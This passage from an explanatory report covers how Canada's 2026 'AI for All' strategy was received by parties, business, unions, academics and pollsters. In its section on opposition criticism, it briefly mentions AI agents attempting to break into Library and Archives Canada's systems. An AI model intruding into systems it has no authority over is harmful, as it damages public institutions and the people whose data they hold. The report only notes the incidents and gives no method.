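Other federal councils are more secretive. For example, the terms of the Government of Canada's *Tripartite Advisory Council for Labour Policy* (2026) make its advice to ministers confidential. If the National Council's advice were also confidential, access-to-information requests might reveal little of it, because federal law generally lets officials withhold advice to ministers for 20 years.

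The National Council could adopt the older council's format and publish a short summary of each meeting without naming who held which opinion. It could also publish its formal recommendations after perhaps six months, with a reply from the responsible minister. That would give ministers time to consider the advice privately, and the public could still see whether they had followed it.

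## How was the strategy received?

Businesses and AI institutes mostly welcomed AI for All, while opposition parties, some unions and many academics criticised it. Both supporters and critics wanted more detail and firmer dates.

The government has since filled several of the gaps, and it tabled its two main bills within 11 days. The gaps that remain, such as binding safety rules for AI developers, look more like policy choices than unfinished work. The main polls came out just before the plan, so it is hard to tell what the public thinks of it.

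### What did the opposition parties say?

Deputy Conservative leader Melissa Lantsman called the launch "a lot of fanfare, short on details", according to The Canadian Press' *Quick Quotes* (2026). In a Conservative Party statement, she said the 2017 strategy had delivered no results and that the Liberals couldn't say how many jobs or productivity gains the new money would produce. Her first claim is wrong, since the 2017 money created research chairs that still exist. Her second is partly right, because the new strategy sets targets for jobs and productivity but doesn't show how the spending would achieve them.

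The Conservatives share some of the government's aims, including more sovereign computing and keeping intellectual property in Canada. Their position on regulation is less clear. Taylor reported in *As Carney releases his government AI strategy* (2026) that Lantsman asked for guard rails, but in her statement she also attacked a series of Liberal bills on digital regulation and didn't say which rules the party would prefer.

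The most specific Conservative criticism came on 15 June, when MP Raquel Dancho asked Solomon at a Commons committee why cybersecurity wasn't a pillar of the strategy. She pointed out that only about 2 percent of the money went to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, whose main job isn't cyberdefence. Solomon replied that the separate Defence Industrial Strategy funds cybersecurity (Comité permanent de l'industrie et de la technologie, *Témoignages*, 2026, French transcript). He added that Canada had access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that raised fears about cyberattacks.

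Dancho's complaint looks stronger now because the second attempt by AI agents to get into Library and Archives Canada's systems came six days before the hearing.

NDP leader Avi Lewis said the strategy should have been called "All in for AI" and that it was "heavy on hype, but light on the right guardrails" (NDP, 2026). He welcomed its acknowledgement of surveillance pricing but wanted a ban. Lewis also said the government was imposing AI without any public debate. More than 11,300 people and organisations took part in the consultation, so it would be fairer to say the debate was rushed.

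At the June committee hearing, the Bloc Québécois also focused on workers, asking what would protect those who have to use AI on the job.

### Why did supporters like it?

Supporters liked the strategy's breadth, its numerical targets and its attention to trust. Solomon told the committee that one camp thought any regulation would hurt the economy and another wanted to stop building AI infrastructure altogether, and he placed the government in neither.

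The strategy appealed to organizations with different interests. OpenAI, a US company that sells AI models, praised Canada's leadership. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, praised Canada for choosing AI that isn't "rented from a handful of foreign providers". Both could find something to like because the strategy promises adoption and independence without always making clear which takes priority.

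University of Toronto professor Arvind Gupta defended the 60 percent adoption target as "extremely ambitious" but necessary, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy draws mixed reviews from across tech ecosystem*. Judging by recent growth rates, the target is less ambitious than Gupta suggested. But it gives the public a number to hold the government to, unlike a general promise to encourage AI.

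The research institutes were the most enthusiastic. Mila's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) called the plan a "decisive framework", and Obvia (2026), a Québec research network, found it "balanced and coherent". CEIMIA, a Montréal centre for responsible AI, offered to help carry it out. Solomon quoted Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder, as saying that the strategy called for safe and ethical AI that benefits society as a whole.

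Many of these supporters stand to gain from the plan. Mila is due to share the $130 million for commercialization, and Gupta sat on the task force that advised the government. According to The Walrus' *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026), Fenwick McKelvey of Concordia University noticed the same pattern on LinkedIn, where the excited posts came from people who benefit from the strategy. The supporters' praise is therefore weaker evidence than praise from people with nothing at stake, though they may still be right.

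### Was business really on side?

Corporate Canada broadly backed the strategy, Balakrishnan and Chouiekh reported in *Bay Street backs Canada’s AI strategy* (2026). Manulife's AI chief called it an "important shift", and the head of Thomson Reuters agreed with its emphasis on accountability and trust. But five of the six largest banks didn't respond to questions about how the strategy would affect their own use of AI, and the sixth referred the questions to the banks' lobby group. Several of the warmest comments came from Deloitte and KPMG, which sell advice on adopting AI.

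Andrea Johnson, a corporate lawyer at Dentons, worried that treating data as a "national asset" could make it harder for foreign buyers to acquire. She also said the plan lacked the tax reform needed to match American conditions for entrepreneurs.

The technology sector was divided. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, said too many Canadian ideas had grown elsewhere and that this should change with AI, The Logic reported. MaRS, a Toronto innovation hub, and the venture capital association also welcomed the strategy. But Laurent Carbonneau of the Council of Canadian Innovators said the strategy spread its priorities too widely and lacked a clear road map for building globally competitive companies.

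Louis Têtu of the software company Coveo, another task force member, told BetaKit that the strategy was "beyond my expectations". But The Canadian Press (2026) reported that he was taking a wait-and-see approach because he doubted the strategy would bring more money into AI companies. He may have liked the plan but doubted that Ottawa would carry it out, a common position in the industry.

The harshest business critic was Daniel Wigdor, who runs the Toronto company AXL. He told BetaKit that the plan would "train everyone to be good customers of the American mega brands". That criticism fits the strategy's targets better than its spending. About half of the new money goes to the Compute Access Fund and the Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which support companies that develop AI, and the later investment in Cohere shifts spending further towards AI development.

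### What did unions, academics and rights advocates say?

Bea Bruske, president of the Canadian Labour Congress, welcomed the government's "proactive approach" but called for stronger AI laws and independent oversight. NUPGE, the public employees' federation, went further and argued that sensitive AI systems and data centres should be publicly owned, because a foreign company could later buy a private Canadian owner. It also wanted laws that make it easier to unionize, so that workers could bargain over how employers introduce AI.

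The Walrus published eight responses a day after the launch, and nearly all the contributors thought the strategy's protections were too weak. The headline that experts "hate" the strategy was a slight exaggeration, though. Maroussia Lévesque, a former Global Affairs Canada analyst, praised the plans for talent and alliances, and the AI entrepreneur Sheldon Fernandez thought the diagnosis of Canada's position was strong.

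Blair Attard-Frost of the University of Alberta argued that voluntary certification and private talks with AI companies wouldn't earn Canadians' trust. Attard-Frost made this criticism even though they hold a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, part of a program the strategy is expanding.

Vass Bednar of the Canadian Shield Institute compared AI to the plane that took her to Ottawa for the launch. She said she trusted the plane without being an aviation expert because it is regulated and took her where it was supposed to. The comparison is a good argument against the idea that AI literacy alone will build trust, since few passengers understand how planes fly.

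Other contributors objected to the goal itself. Cynthia Khoo, a lawyer and senior fellow at the Citizen Lab, said the government had asked how to adopt AI before asking whether it should, and that the term "human rights" never appeared in the document. Alissa Centivany and four colleagues argued that AI often fails to deliver, citing a Canada Revenue Agency chatbot that was wrong 67 percent of the time. That figure appears to come from an Auditor General's test with only six questions, and the chatbot was much weaker than today's models, so the result is poor evidence about AI in general.

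Danica Pawlick-Potts, a York University researcher and member of the Alexis Nakota Sioux First Nation, said the strategy made no reference to Indigenous rights and sovereignty and ignored the fact that much of the new infrastructure would stand on treaty land. ISED does mention Indigenous self-determination over AI, but Lévesque noted that it attached no specific funding to that commitment. Pawlick-Potts's point about land is harder to answer, because a commitment about how AI is built doesn't give a community a say over a nearby data centre.

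The environmental group Stand.earth said in *Canada’s AI strategy falls short on protecting communities* (2026) that the strategy failed to address data centres' effects on water, air and energy bills.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a University of Ottawa professor, told BetaKit he was glad that nothing in the strategy suggested age verification or a ban on AI for young people. But six days after the launch, the government tabled Bill C-34, which includes age checks and a ban on social media accounts for under-16s.

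### Has the government supplied the missing details?

The Canadian Press' *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy* (2026) described the strategy as a "high-level document" that was light on timelines. The same day, Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) reported that Conservatives and independent experts found it "very short on details".

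By early December, the government had dealt with some of the main gaps that critics raised in June.

| Missing in June | Position by early December |
| --- | --- |
| Timelines | Dates for some programs, including the literacy courses, but not for AI certification |
| Estimate of job losses | Still none |
| Privacy bill | Tabled on 15 June, not yet law |
| Online safety bill | Tabled on 10 June, in committee |
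| Tax changes for entrepreneurs | An incentive proposed in Budget 2026 |
| Binding safety rules for developers of the most capable AI | Still none |

The budget also set aside $176 million over five years for the regulator that would enforce both bills, BetaKit (2026) reported.

Some of the original complaint was unfair, since a national strategy can't contain the full text of every law and program that follows it. But the bills came so soon afterwards that the government could probably have launched everything together. Taylor Owen, a task force member, said that putting substantive protections in the strategy itself would have shown Canadians that their safety and rights were a core part of the country's AI ambitions, according to Rieger (2026), in *Is Canada’s AI strategy a plan of action?*

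The government hasn't filled two of the gaps at all, one on job losses and the other on safety. Officials could presumably have estimated job losses, since they ran a high-adoption scenario to count new jobs. On safety, ministers have chosen voluntary measures and international talks. Brent Arnold, who chairs the Canadian Internet Society, said in National Magazine that "instead of regulating AI, they're regulating digital spaces". More detail won't settle the disagreement over safety, because critics like Arnold want a different policy.

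### What do the polls show?

In a survey published on 2 June, shortly before the strategy came out, 68 percent of Canadian respondents said governments should impose significant regulations on AI and technology companies even if this slowed innovation, according to Wealth Professional's *Canadians back tougher AI oversight but doubt governments can keep pace*. Only 16 percent would let AI companies regulate themselves.

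The 68 percent is more impressive because the question mentioned a drawback of significant regulation. But the alternative, self-regulation, is extreme, and some people who chose significant regulation might have preferred a few light rules.

*Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (Angus Reid Institute, 2026) reports that three-quarters of respondents doubted any government could keep up with AI, which suggests that new laws may not quickly restore trust. This appears to be the same poll of about 1,800 people that found widespread opposition to nearby data centres, with city dwellers about as opposed as rural residents.

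Angus Reid also found broad agreement that companies should pay if they replace workers with AI, according to Fric and Fournier's *Canadians Want AI Regulated — And Taxed* (2026). Neither the strategy nor any of the parties' launch-day statements proposed such a charge.

An Ipsos survey published the same week found that 67 percent of Canadians felt nervous about AI and 26 percent felt excited, according to The Walrus. These groups can overlap, since a person can feel both.

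None of these results measures support for AI for All, because the fieldwork preceded the strategy. Someone who wants strict regulation might still like free training or a Canadian supercomputer. The angry online comments that Docto collected in *'No one asked for this'* (2026) are an even poorer guide, because people content with a government plan rarely post about it.

### How did it look from abroad?

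Foreign coverage was limited and dealt less with Canadian politics. The American technology site Engadget called the strategy "questionable" in its headline (Campbell, 2026, *Canada Prime Minister Mark Carney announces questionable national AI strategy*), but its summary focused on data protection and adoption.

Lévesque argued that Canada was copying the American model of huge data centres and ever larger AI models. She would prefer smaller, specialised models that run in local data centres. These would use less power, but small models can't yet replace the largest ones for difficult work. The two countries also differ on regulation. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 began with removing rules, while Canada's strategy begins with protecting people.

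Carney pitched the strategy to foreign investors at the Canada Investment Summit in Toronto on 14 September. He said it had a "singular focus on empowering people", but also told investors, "If you need clean, affordable power, and who doesn't, Canada is your answer" (Jones, 2026, *Carney pitches Canada's AI for All strategy to global investors*).

This promise was hard to reconcile with the strategy, in which ISED acknowledges that little power is available for large AI projects today. It also risked annoying voters at home. Hundreds of people had rallied against data centres in Vancouver in May, as Phan Nay reported in *Canada’s AI Gamble Faces A Worker Backlash* (2026).

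### Has opinion changed since June?

The criticism has changed over time, but it is less clear whether the level of support has. In June, people mostly complained that the strategy lacked detail. In July, a commentary in The Source (2026) objected that the pillars on protecting and empowering Canadians seemed to get the least money. By autumn, critics were arguing about particular decisions, such as those on the new privacy regulator's independence and the secret terms of the Cohere deal.

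Some groups got part of what they wanted. Unions gained a labour advisory council, and startups welcomed the promise of 500 megawatts of computing capacity. The AI hacking incidents strengthened the case made by critics of the safety measures.

It is much less clear whether ordinary Canadians have changed their minds. Pollsters could find out by repeating the June questions and adding one about the strategy, preferably after asking whether respondents have heard of it.
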